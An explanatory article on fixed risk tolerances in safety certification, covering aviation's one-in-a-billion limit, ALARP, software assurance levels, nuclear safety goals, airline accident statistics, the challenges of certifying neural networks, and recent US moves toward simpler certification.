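# Fixed risk tolerances and rare catastrophic events in certifying engineered systems and neural networks

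## How a system is certified against a stated level of risk

Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or an independent assessor, that a system meets stated safety requirements for a stated use. An airliner must be certified before it carries passengers, and comparable approvals exist for trains, reactors and new car models. Regulators often set a numerical limit in advance on how frequently a given class of harm may occur, and the manufacturer has to show that its design stays under it. A fixed risk tolerance is a limit that stays the same as use grows and time passes. The best-known example is civil aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

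Defenders of fixed risk limits cite the safety record of the industries that use them. Critics answer that a few very large events cause most of the harm over long periods, and that a fixed limit and the evidence behind it can fail to account for these events. The debate now includes neural networks, programs that acquire their behavior from examples, because manufacturers want to put them into aircraft, trains and cars.

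### Hazard, severity and expected loss

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide that Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote for its own staff, gives the example of water on a staircase. Severity is how bad the harm would be, in injuries, deaths or money. Probability is how likely the harm is, and it means little without an exposure, which is the amount of use over which the failure can occur. Engineers count exposure in hours, miles, reactor-years or, for software, inputs.

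Expected loss is the product of severity, probability and exposure. If a fault in a train door occurs on average once in a million hours of running and injures one person each time, a railway that runs its trains for five million hours should expect five injuries. If it doubles its service, it should expect ten, even though the fault is no more likely in any given hour. For a whole system, analysts add up the expected losses from every hazard they have identified.

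Aviation regulators sort failures into classes by severity and set a tolerated probability for each class, rather than limiting that total. The table below condenses the scheme in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how manufacturers can show that a large airplane's systems comply with the agency's safety rule.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Tolerated probability per flight hour |
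|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

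Each step up in severity cuts the tolerated probability by a factor of a hundred. These probabilities are averages, which the FAA calculates separately for each type of airplane. It divides the number of times a failure is expected to occur over the operating life of all airplanes of that type by the total hours they will fly. The most severe class has no upper limit on harm, so a failure that would kill two people must meet the same probability limit as one that would destroy a full airliner.

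### A limit, a design rule and a duty

A numerical limit gives a clear stopping point because a design complies once its calculated probability falls below the limit. The FAA still treats its numbers with some caution. Data on component failures are seldom precise enough for an exact answer, so the agency can accept a figure up to three times the limit for the two most severe classes. It also treats meeting the numbers as part of the evidence a design needs, not necessarily all of it.

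A design rule does not depend on estimating a probability. The main design rule in aviation is that no single failure may be catastrophic. The manufacturer must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and must design the airplane to survive that failure. The manufacturer may exclude a failure only if any experienced engineer would agree that it would not happen, and may not use a probability calculation to justify the exclusion.

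Manufacturers often satisfy the rule by duplicating systems, for instance by adding a second hydraulic system. If two units each fail once in 100,000 flights, and they fail independently, both will fail on the same flight once in 10 billion flights. This calculation is invalid if a single event, such as a fire, can destroy both units, which engineers call a common-cause failure. To account for this, the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

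British law relies more on a duty to keep reducing risk. Under ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", whoever creates a risk must adopt each measure that would reduce it unless the money, time or trouble required is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Court of Appeal set out this test in 1949, in a case against the National Coal Board. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly proportionate.

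Unlike an ordinary cost-benefit test, ALARP can require safety measures whose costs exceed their benefits, and the larger the risk, the larger the excess it can require. Inspectors settle most cases by comparing a site with accepted good practice, and they reserve the formal weighing of costs and benefits for complex, novel or high-hazard cases. A better safety device does not become compulsory just because it is on sale, but sound evidence that a hazard is much worse than people thought does call for stronger controls.

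If a design easily meets a fixed risk limit, the manufacturer has nothing more to do under that limit alone, but ALARP still requires it to add an inexpensive safeguard that would meaningfully reduce the risk. A certification system can use both approaches. The American rule includes a similar requirement, as manufacturers must eliminate dangerous hidden failures as far as is practical in addition to meeting the numerical limits.

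### A judgment before wide use

When an aircraft type is approved, it has flown little more than test flights, though the fleet will fly for decades. The evidence for a very low failure rate is therefore mostly indirect.

Aircraft manufacturers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list every function of the airplane and its systems and consider what would happen if it stopped or misbehaved, taking into account the phase of flight and the weather. The severity of the effect determines both the tolerated probability and the depth of analysis. Engineers then work out what the failure of each part would lead to. They also work backward from a disaster to find the combinations of failures that could produce it, a method called fault tree analysis, and combine the failure rates of the parts to calculate the disaster's probability. Where necessary, they use ground, flight and simulator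 tests to check their assumptions about the effects of failures.

Software is hard to include in this arithmetic because it does not wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the first day and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise. The FAA accepts that testing every state of a complex system is impossible or impractical. Regulators instead look at how the developers worked, an approach called development assurance. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, requires developers to write down what the program must do, break that down into detailed requirements, tie each of these to code and check the result. The requirements are stricter for software whose failure would have worse consequences. This process does not produce a failure rate for the code, but regulators accept disciplined work as a reason to believe that few serious mistakes remain.

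In several industries the applicant gathers all of this into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes the process on European railways, where an independent assessor examines the system together with its safety case. The applicant may argue that the system follows a recognized code of practice, that it is at least as safe as a similar system already in service, or that explicit analysis shows the risk is low enough. British chemical sites with the greatest potential for a major accident submit a comparable document, called a safety report. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (the regulations on major accident hazards), the report should demonstrate that the site's risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

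The FAA wants calculation to supplement engineering and operational judgment, not replace it, and asks manufacturers to justify their assumptions and data. If a system is too new for good data, manufacturers should build in extra caution. They can later relax some of that caution based on experience in service, for example by lengthening the interval between checks.

### Heavy tails

Expected loss is an average, so activities with very different patterns of harm can have the same expected loss. It is one death a year both for an activity that kills one person every year and for an activity with a one-in-a-thousand chance, each year, of killing a thousand people.

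Two hypothetical industries have each had ten accidents. The deaths per accident were 3, 4, 2, 5, 3, 4, 6, 3, 2 and 4 in the first industry, and 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 2 and 183 in the second. After nine accidents, the second industry looked safer, with 17 deaths against 32. Its tenth accident then caused 183 of its 200 total deaths, while the worst accident in the first industry caused 6 of 36.

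A heavy tail tends to produce records like the second one. The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the rare, large values lie. Adult height has a light tail, because nobody is ten times as tall as the average person and the tallest people add almost nothing to a city's combined height. Wealth has a heavy tail, since a few fortunes can make up much of a city's total. In the most extreme cases, which are described with power laws, the average never stabilizes, however much data one collects. Rare-event dominance is the condition in which a few very large events account for most of the harm over a long period.

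Ten accidents are far too few to establish what kind of tail an industry's accident distribution has. A short record from a heavy-tailed hazard will usually look reassuring, because the event that would dominate the record has probably not happened yet.

### Programmed and learned behavior

Conventional software follows written instructions. A requirement might state that an alarm must sound if the airplane is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A reviewer can find the lines of code that carry this out and test them at 499 feet and at 501. This link is called *traceability*, and it means that every requirement leads to some code and every piece of code leads back to a requirement. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which presents aviation as a model for regulating AI, stresses that engineers can validate such code systematically against strictly defined requirements.

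A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To build one that finds runways in camera images, developers collect images in which people have marked the runway. A training program then adjusts the weights until the network's output agrees closely with the markings. Developers don't have to write rules for what a runway looks like, which is useful because nobody knows how to write ones that would work in rain, glare and snow. Delseny and colleagues write that data essentially determine the behavior of a learned component, while instructions determine that of a classical one.

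Traceability breaks down for neural networks because, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains, the source code amounts to the training process and the weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. A reviewer who opens the weights file finds only numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular requirement. The paper also describes the output as non-deterministic by design, which is too strong in general. A network whose weights are frozen before delivery will normally give the same answer to the same image every time, but its answer to an untested image is uncertain.

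Aviation standards also call for documents and for phases completed in sequence, whereas machine-learning teams train a network, measure it, gather more data and train it again. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a recurring problem across aviation uses of AI.

Even careful training leaves errors, which Delseny and colleagues trace to three sources. The chosen kind of model may be unable to represent the right answer exactly, the training program may settle on weights that are good but not the best, and the training examples are only a sample of what the system will meet in service. Regulators worry most about the third source. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says the main challenge is gaining enough confidence that a trained model will perform adequately on operational data it did not meet in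 training. EASA (2026) adds that such systems may be sensitive to changes in their operating context.

An image classifier can fail on an unfamiliar input without any visible sign. It typically divides a score of 100 percent among the categories in its training data. It does this even for a picture that fits none of them, so it may give a flooded road a score of 99 percent for "runway". The score compares the categories with one another but does not measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training data.

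Nothing has broken when this happens, so it is hard to handle with a method built around failures. Car manufacturers had the same problem. Their main standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, covers faults in hardware and software. Delseny and colleagues recount that a working group had to write a companion standard for functions that create danger while working exactly as built. Developers who follow the companion standard sort driving situations into known and unknown, safe and unsafe, and try to shrink the set that is both unknown and unsafe. In aviation, EASA has proposed "learning assurance", which replaces line-by-line checks on code with planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model.

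### The positions and the questions between them

Defenders of fixed tolerances hold that limits set in advance, combined with design rules and development controls, are a workable way to keep catastrophic failures rare. Advocates of simpler certification think that some of the procedure adds too little safety to justify its cost, and that it can keep better equipment out of use. People who stress rare-event dominance object that a cap on how often each failure occurs is a poor guide to total harm when a few events cause most of it. Others want to extend certification to deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, by changing the evidence required while keeping the same level of safety. EASA takes this view and insists that AI cannot lower safety expectations. One person can hold more than one of these positions.

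They differ on whether anyone can show, before a system is in wide use, that it will fail only once in a billion hours. They also differ on whether accidents come from the causes assessors listed or from ones they left out, and on whether the tolerated risk should stay fixed or tighten as more systems enter service, the worst possible harm grows and more years pass.

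## The case for fixed risk tolerances

By publishing a limit, the regulator decides how safe is safe enough before anyone applies. A manufacturer submitting a finished design has already spent billions and has customers waiting, so an official who had to choose the standard then would be under heavy pressure to accept whatever the design achieves. With a fixed limit, every applicant must meet the same figure, outsiders can look it up, and the regulator's engineers can check the applicant's calculation line by line. If the calculated risk is too high, the manufacturer has to change the design or find better evidence.

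A numerical limit also leaves designers free to choose how they meet it. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, quotes an early airworthiness code that required designers to guard chain sprockets so that a chain could not jam. Such a rule may block a better solution, and it does not apply to an airplane without chains. The automatic landing systems that appeared in the early 1960s had so many connections to other equipment that such rules no longer worked. Authorities began to specify the level of safety they expected and left designers to show, by analysis and tests, that their systems reached it.

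Applicants also get equal treatment on some of the inputs to their risk calculations. The FAA publishes probabilities for outside events, such as one cargo fire in 25 million flights, that any applicant may use without further justification. An applicant who prefers a different figure must support it with statistics or service experience. For conditions in which the airplane is meant to operate, such as low cloud, applicants should normally use a probability of 1, so they cannot make a failure look rarer by assuming good weather.

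Fixed limits still leave some room for bargaining, because each limit depends on the failure's severity class, which people assign. A manufacturer that rates a failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic gets a limit a hundred times looser. Boeing underrated the severity of a flight-control function's failure in this way on the 737 MAX.

### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the aviation figure for Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA retraces their reasoning in an appendix to its 2024 circular:

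1. Severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Roughly a tenth of them came from the design of the airplane's systems. Concorde's systems should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷).
3. An airplane has perhaps 100 different system failures that could destroy it. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives each one 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion hours.

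The division by 100 came later than the other steps. The Concorde standard capped only the total for all catastrophic failure conditions. During Concorde's certification, the British found that adding up every condition to check the total was onerous and somewhat impractical. They assumed there were no more than 100 and gave each an equal share, so engineers could assess one condition at a time.

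These inputs are round numbers, and two accounts of them differ, though both arrive at one in a billion. Vincent starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, with systems accounting for four per 10 million hours, and presents the target of one per 10 million as a deliberate improvement. In the FAA's account, the target only held systems to their existing share of accidents.

The assumption of 100 conditions matters more. If a complex airplane had 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, all of them would pass, but together they would cause an accident every 3.3 million hours, three times as often as the British intended. In practice many conditions fall far below the limit, which lowers the total. Because the number of conditions and their probabilities both vary, the limit for a single condition controls the total only loosely.

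The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 because designers were giving airplanes more and more functions whose loss could be catastrophic, and the agency wanted to keep this from making catastrophic accidents more likely. American and European regulators aligned their requirements later in the 1980s, and the 2024 revision aligned their severity classes. The probabilities have not changed since Concorde. The FAA says it has kept them because airplanes certified using these probabilities, fail-safe design and engineering judgment have continued to show acceptable safety in service.

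Commercial jets have logged 1.969 billion flight hours since 1959, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). If every one of those jets had been subject to a failure at exactly the limit of one in a billion hours, that failure would have happened about twice. This fits the FAA's definition in words, under which nobody should expect a catastrophic condition to occur during the entire operating life of all airplanes of one type.

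### Limits on the use of the number

The FAA warns against reading the figure alone. The figure applies only to what the agency calls "statistically controllable" hazards, chiefly the failure of parts whose failure rates engineers can estimate. It is not a goal or a forecast for the accident rate, and it does not relax the rule against catastrophic single failures. If a failure condition has occurred in service, or relevant experience indicates that it can, a computed probability below one in a billion does not establish compliance.

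The calculation also leaves out human error, because the agency considers it infeasible at present to assign probabilities to mistakes by crews and mechanics. If a warning is recognizable and responding to it does not overload the crew, the analyst may assume that the crew responds correctly. Specialists have to review that assumption, in a simulator if necessary, but the calculation then treats a correct response as certain. The final probability may therefore be very small partly because it omits a likely source of trouble.

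The clearest case in which a design meets the number and still fails involves a latent failure, one that nobody notices when it happens. The FAA gives an example with flights of 2.5 hours. One part, which can be called A, fails once in 10 million hours, so its chance of failing on a given flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Another part, L, fails four times in a million hours, but its failure stays hidden until mechanics check it, which they do every 1,000 hours. By the end of that interval, the chance that L has failed is 4 × 10⁻³, or 1 in 250. Losing both parts would be catastrophic. The joint probability is:

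2.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 4 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per flight

Dividing by the length of the flight gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, well within the limit. The design still fails because the probability of the hidden failure exceeds the allowed 1 in 1,000.

The extra limit is needed because an average doesn't show how the risk is spread across airplanes. Shortly before the check is due, about one airplane in 250 is flying with L already broken, and a single further failure on that airplane would be catastrophic. The no-single-failure rule no longer protects its passengers, and nobody knows it. Checking L every 250 hours would reduce the probability to 1 in 1,000. The FAA would prefer a sensor that alerts the crew when L fails, and for catastrophic pairs of this kind the manufacturer must first show that such a remedy is impractical.

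A further limit requires that, once the hidden failure is present, the remaining failures that could destroy the airplane together occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours. In another of the agency's examples, the joint probability is only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, half that of the pair A and L, but the design is unacceptable because, with the hidden part broken, the airplane would depend on a part that fails once in 50,000 hours.

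Meeting both extra limits exactly would not be enough either. A hidden failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000, combined with a remaining risk of one in 100,000 hours, gives a risk of one in 100 million hours, ten times the limit for a catastrophic condition. The manufacturer must reduce one of the two by a factor of ten, or split the reduction between them. These rules make the fixed tolerance considerably stricter than the limit of one in a billion hours alone.

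### Software levels instead of probabilities

The FAA distinguishes failures, in which something stops working as intended, from errors, which are mistakes people make in requirements, design, code or maintenance. Engineers cannot estimate how often an error will cause a failure by running a thousand copies until some break, because every copy contains the same mistake. For the same reason, a second computer running the same program does not protect against a mistake in that program. In the late 1970s, during the certification of early digital systems, engineers concluded that the statistical methods they used for hardware could not predict failures caused by errors.

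Under DO-178C, developers assign each program a level according to the worst failure condition it could contribute to. The level determines how many objectives they must meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Required test coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition shown to affect the outcome by itself |
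| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision tested both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement run at least once |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

For example, suppose an alarm must sound when the airplane is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. At level C, one test in which the alarm sounds may be enough to run the relevant statement. At level B, developers also need a test in which the alarm stays silent. At level A, they must show that altitude and landing gear each independently affect the alarm, which takes three tests: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. Someone other than the person who did the work must also perform many of the level A checks.

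Level A describes how carefully a program was developed, and nobody can convert that into a failure rate of one per billion hours. Critics can fairly object that the best-known tolerance in engineering does not cover software, which carries out most of a modern aircraft's new functions. A defender can answer that the regulator is being honest about the limits of its methods, since an invented failure rate would make the calculation look complete without making the software safer. That answer is reasonable, but it means the case for the software's safety rests on the quality of the development process rather than on the numerical tolerance.

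### Fixed limits in other industries

IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic protection systems, uses a similar scale of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each step up cuts the tolerated failure rate by a factor of ten. Its users include makers of equipment that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high, and the railway and car industries have standards derived from it.

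| Integrity level | Systems needed once a year or less: chance of failing when needed | Systems in frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once in 10 years, and the operator will tolerate a burst tank no more than once in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 500 times the plant needs it, which puts it in SIL 2. An acceptable calculated failure rate is not enough here either. The designer must also provide a minimum amount of redundancy and show that the design process was good enough for that level.

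IEC 61508 fixes its levels but, unlike the aviation scheme, lets the people who apply it decide what accident frequency is tolerable. Two operators with identical tanks can therefore end up with different levels if they, or their national regulators, tolerate different risks. The fixed levels provide a common vocabulary and common methods, but less of the equal treatment that makes a fixed limit attractive.

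Nuclear regulators came to use numerical risk estimates by a different route. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review of a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official historian, describes how early reactor engineers imagined the worst accident they thought could reasonably happen and designed the plant to contain it. This method did not give the probability of a major accident, which the public increasingly wanted to know. In the early 1970s a team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, calculated that probability by tracing chains of component failures through a plant with about 20,000 safety components. The work took 60 person-years, and in 1974 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that the odds of a significant meltdown were below one in a million, five years before part of the core at Three Mile Island melted.

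The Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, a reactor accident should add at most 0.1 percent to their risk of accidental death from other causes, and plant operation should add at most 0.1 percent to their risk of fatal cancer. These risks are hard to calculate for each plant, so regulators mostly use core damage frequency instead, which is how often the fuel would overheat enough to be seriously damaged. The benchmark of about one event in 10,000 reactor-years guides the agency's decisions, but plants are not legally required to prove that they meet it.

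Spread over the hours of a year, the benchmark is roughly one event in 88 million hours. Aviation's figure of one in a billion is much lower, but it covers one failure condition among perhaps 100, whereas the nuclear benchmark covers a whole plant. Nuclear analysts also include operator mistakes in their estimates, which the FAA does not attempt. Comparing the numbers across industries is therefore misleading unless one also compares what they cover.

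In the nuclear industry, the calculations have probably been more useful for finding weak points than for certifying a total risk. They rank the ways a plant can fail, and that ranking is valuable even when the total is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer credits their wider use after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl with a more than fourfold drop in the rate of nuclear "events", most of them small equipment failures. Operators also changed their training, procedures and control rooms in the same period, so the drop cannot be due to the calculations alone.

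### The airline safety record

Defenders of fixed tolerances can point to the strong safety record of airlines. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, and eight of them were fatal. Airlines had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights over the five years to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million over the five years to 2016. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported 85 accidents in 2025, four of them fatal. The two bodies cover different flights and define accidents differently, but both found that deaths rose in 2025. A single crash accounted for 260 of the 387 deaths in ICAO's count.

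The arithmetic behind the one-in-a-billion limit suggests that something other than the limit is holding the accident rate down. Boeing counted 31 fatal accidents among large commercial jets from 2016 to 2025. Those jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, and 31 accidents in ten such years would be one per 25 million hours. Traffic was much lower during the pandemic, so the true rate is somewhat worse, perhaps one per 20 million. If an aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, system failures alone would cause one accident per 10 million hours. Fatal accidents from all causes now happen about half as often as that.

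Boeing's count leaves out the June 2025 crash of Air India flight 171 because its cause was still undetermined. Including it would barely change the accident rate but would add 241 onboard deaths to the decade's total of 1,115.

The timing also suggests that the limit does not deserve most of the credit. The limit has stayed the same for half a century, yet Boeing found that the fatal accident rate fell by 60 percent between the last two decades alone. Boeing also describes dramatic improvement in the first decade of the jet age, long before the FAA adopted the limit in 1982. The timing is not conclusive, because a constant limit could still produce a gradual decline if airplanes certified under it slowly replaced older ones.

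Accident rates for different generations of airplane help to test that explanation. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives a ten-year average of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for the newest generation, whose computers keep pilots from exceeding safe flight limits, and 0.12 for the generation before it. Manufacturers of both generations worked to essentially the same numerical limit, so the threefold difference must have other causes. Airbus credits technology and safety culture. But Airbus has an interest in showing that newer airplanes are safer, and differences between the airlines that fly each generation may explain part of the gap.

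Accident rates differ even more between regions. In IATA's five-year averages for jets, airlines registered in Africa had 5.37 accidents per million flights, almost 40 times the rate of 0.14 in North Asia. Yet airlines in both regions often fly the same models, which passed the same certification. The African rate is imprecise because it reflects only about three accidents a year, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. Maintenance, training, airports and government oversight are more plausible explanations. In 2025, airlines on IATA's safety-audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for those outside it. Careful airlines may be more likely to seek an audit, so this difference does not measure the effect of the audit itself.

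Many accidents have little to do with the failures that manufacturers calculate. IATA lists tail strikes, landing gear events, runway excursions and damage on the ground as the most common kinds in 2025. ICAO attributes more than half of the year's fatal accidents to five high-risk categories, including mid-air collisions and crews flying a working airplane into the ground. A lower probability of hydraulic failure in the jet would not have prevented the collision between a regional jet and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) links to weaknesses in airspace design, oversight and risk management.

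Accident investigation has probably done more than the numerical risk tolerance to reduce accidents of these kinds. After earlier disasters, regulators required equipment that warns pilots of rising terrain and of other aircraft on a collision course. That process depends on investigators finishing and publishing their work, but IATA found that states had completed only 63 percent of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as their international obligations require.

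The limit may still deserve some credit for airliner safety. The overall fatal accident rate fell while manufacturers were putting computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, even though the added complexity could have made system failures a growing cause of accidents. The FAA attributes the acceptable record to fail-safe design combined with judgment and calculation. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of these influences, because every modern airliner fleet has all of them. The limit's most visible contribution is to everyday engineering decisions. Designers use it to decide whether two hydraulic systems are enough or a third is necessary, and airlines use it to determine whether mechanics must check a hidden part every 1,000 hours or every 250.

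Those decisions are only as reliable as the failure rates and assumptions behind them, which regulators rarely recheck once an airplane is in service. Vincent notes that no systematic process confirms that the assumptions stay valid over an aircraft type's operating life, although an accident or incident may prompt a review. Modern airplanes transmit enough data to make continuous checking inexpensive, and he argues that manufacturers should keep testing the original assessment against the fleet's experience and update it as needed.

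## The case for simpler certification

Advocates of simpler certification go further than Vincent and argue that experience in service can replace much of the original assessment for a design with a long record. They accept that a new flight-control computer needs a long analysis, but think authorities demand too much work on equipment that engineers have understood for decades.

### Why less analysis may be enough

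If thousands of airplanes already use a hydraulic valve, its maker can count how often it has failed. Calculating the valve's failure rate requires estimated failure rates for its parts, which are rarely precise, so repeating the calculation for each new airplane adds cost but little information. This argument is weaker for the rarest failures. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion hours, so a record of 100 million hours without a failure cannot establish compliance by itself.

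Slow approval also keeps older equipment in use. In Airbus's figures, the newest generation of airliners had 0.08 fewer fatal accidents per million flights than the generation before it. If certification delays led airlines to make 10 million flights on older airplanes, and the design accounted for the whole difference, the delays would cause 0.8 extra fatal accidents. This estimate is probably too high, because the airlines flying the two generations also differ. The argument is more convincing for software security. AIN's *EASA Strives to Simplify Rotary-wing Rule-making* (2026) reports a clear need to certify security patches far faster than is now possible. Every aircraft with the flaw stays exposed until the authority approves a patch, although a hasty patch can put a new mistake into every aircraft at once.

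A third argument is that simple rules are harder to manipulate. If a calculation multiplies ten estimates and the analyst shades each one down by 20 percent, every estimate may look defensible, yet the result will be about nine times too low. An inspector can check a short rule more directly, provided its wording is precise. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in 2026 to retire the phrases "well within" and "small fraction of" from its standards for radiation doses in reactor accidents, and to use a single limit of 10 rem. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and 10 rem is about a thousand chest X-rays.)

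Certification can become faster without its rules becoming simpler. Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* describes an approach that replaces some physical tests with virtual assessments. This may save years, but it makes approval depend more on a model.

### How the FAA sets the depth of analysis

The FAA already varies how much analysis it expects from applicants. Its circular on system safety includes a flowchart that they may use to decide how deeply to analyze each failure condition. They first classify the condition by severity and then consider what kind of system could cause it.

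The answers depend on a few defined terms. A system is *conventional* if its function, technology and intended use all closely match those of commonly used, approved systems. It is *complex* if its operation, its failures or their effects are hard to understand without analytical methods. The FAA uses "simple" to mean low complexity, but does not define it separately. A *redundant* system has more than one independent way to perform its function.

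| Severity of the failure condition | Kind of system | Analysis that is usually enough |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect, or minor | Any | Appraisal of the design and installation |
| Major or worse | Similar to an approved design | Proof of similarity, supported by service history |
| Major | Simple, or complex but redundant | Qualitative assessment |
| Major | Complex and not redundant | Qualitative assessment, with numbers where necessary |
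| Hazardous or catastrophic | Simple and conventional | Qualitative assessment |
| Hazardous or catastrophic | Anything else | Detailed qualitative and quantitative assessment |

In an appraisal, engineers review the design and its installation without calculating a probability. They mainly need to confirm that the system cannot interfere with other functions. If a failure is plainly harmless, such as the loss of in-flight entertainment, the applicant may skip the functional hazard assessment and rely on the appraisal alone.

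Proving similarity takes more evidence when the possible failure condition is more severe. For a major condition, the applicant lists the differences from the earlier system and explains why that system's service history still applies. If a complex system could cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the applicant must show that it matches the earlier one in every relevant respect, including how it is installed. The applicant must also show that the earlier design complies, which typically requires access to all of its design data. A manufacturer can therefore prove similarity to its own earlier system far more easily than to a competitor's.

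Suppose an aircraft has a hand-operated cable that releases the landing gear when the hydraulics fail, and the manufacturer rates the loss of both the hydraulics and the cable as hazardous. Because such cables are simple and conventional, experienced engineers may judge that the combined failure is rare enough based on the cable's reliability record and its independence from the hydraulics. They would not have to calculate that the failure occurs less than once in 10 million hours.

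A new electronic flight-control system can't use this shortcut, because its total loss would be catastrophic, nobody can predict all its failures by inspection, and no earlier system closely matches it. The manufacturer must do a full fault tree analysis and meet the limit of one in a billion hours. Installing three independent computers may help the design meet that limit, but it doesn't shorten the analysis, because redundancy reduces the required work only for major conditions.

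### Consensus standards for light aircraft

The FAA has gone further for light aircraft. Its rule on the Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC), issued in July 2025, widened a system in which manufacturers declare that their aircraft comply with consensus standards. Industry committees write the standards and the FAA decides whether to accept them, but the agency does not certify the design itself.

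The old rules limited most of these airplanes to 1,320 pounds and two seats. MOSAIC removed the weight limit and allowed up to four seats, if the airplane stalls at 61 knots or less. The stall speed is the lowest speed at which the wings can support the airplane, so an airplane with a low stall speed can land more slowly and usually crashes less violently. Supporters add that the weight limit had discouraged manufacturers from fitting stronger structures and more safety equipment. New privileges for pilots took effect in October 2025, and the FAA set the new aircraft certification rules to take effect on July 24, 2026.

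MOSAIC lets more manufacturers skip a full FAA design review but keeps technical standards and limits on the aircraft's size and speed. It also caps the number of seats, which limits how many people on board can die in a single crash and makes the lighter procedure easier to justify than it would be for an airliner.

### The overhaul of US nuclear licensing

In Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, President Trump told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The order's goals include raising US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. By November 2026 the NRC had completed several changes to its procedures, but some of its largest proposals were still pending.

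A final NRC rule lets companies use test data from government demonstration reactors in commercial license applications. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), they must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. This resembles the FAA's test of similarity because applicants get credit for earlier evidence only where it applies to the new plant.

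Another rule assigns contested hearings to one of three tracks based on the application's complexity. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports a target of about a year for most cases. Hearings will run alongside the staff's technical review rather than after it. The rule saves time without changing the standards for a license.

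On November 12, the NRC also announced a direct final rule narrowing the work of its independent advisory committee on reactor safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including those involving "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies.

The pending proposals would go further. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page reactor licensing proposal that the NRC released in July. A separate proposal released the same day would end the duty to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the radiation-protection counterpart of Britain's ALARP.

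#### Replacing a duty with fixed limits

A nuclear plant or hospital must now keep radiation doses below fixed limits and reduce them further where reasonable. The annual limit is 100 millirem for a member of the public and 5,000 millirem for a worker. The proposal would keep these limits but replace the duty to go lower with a "graded approach", in which the required precautions increase as expected doses approach the limit. For example, a site might have to provide radiation training once expected doses pass a set percentage of the limit.

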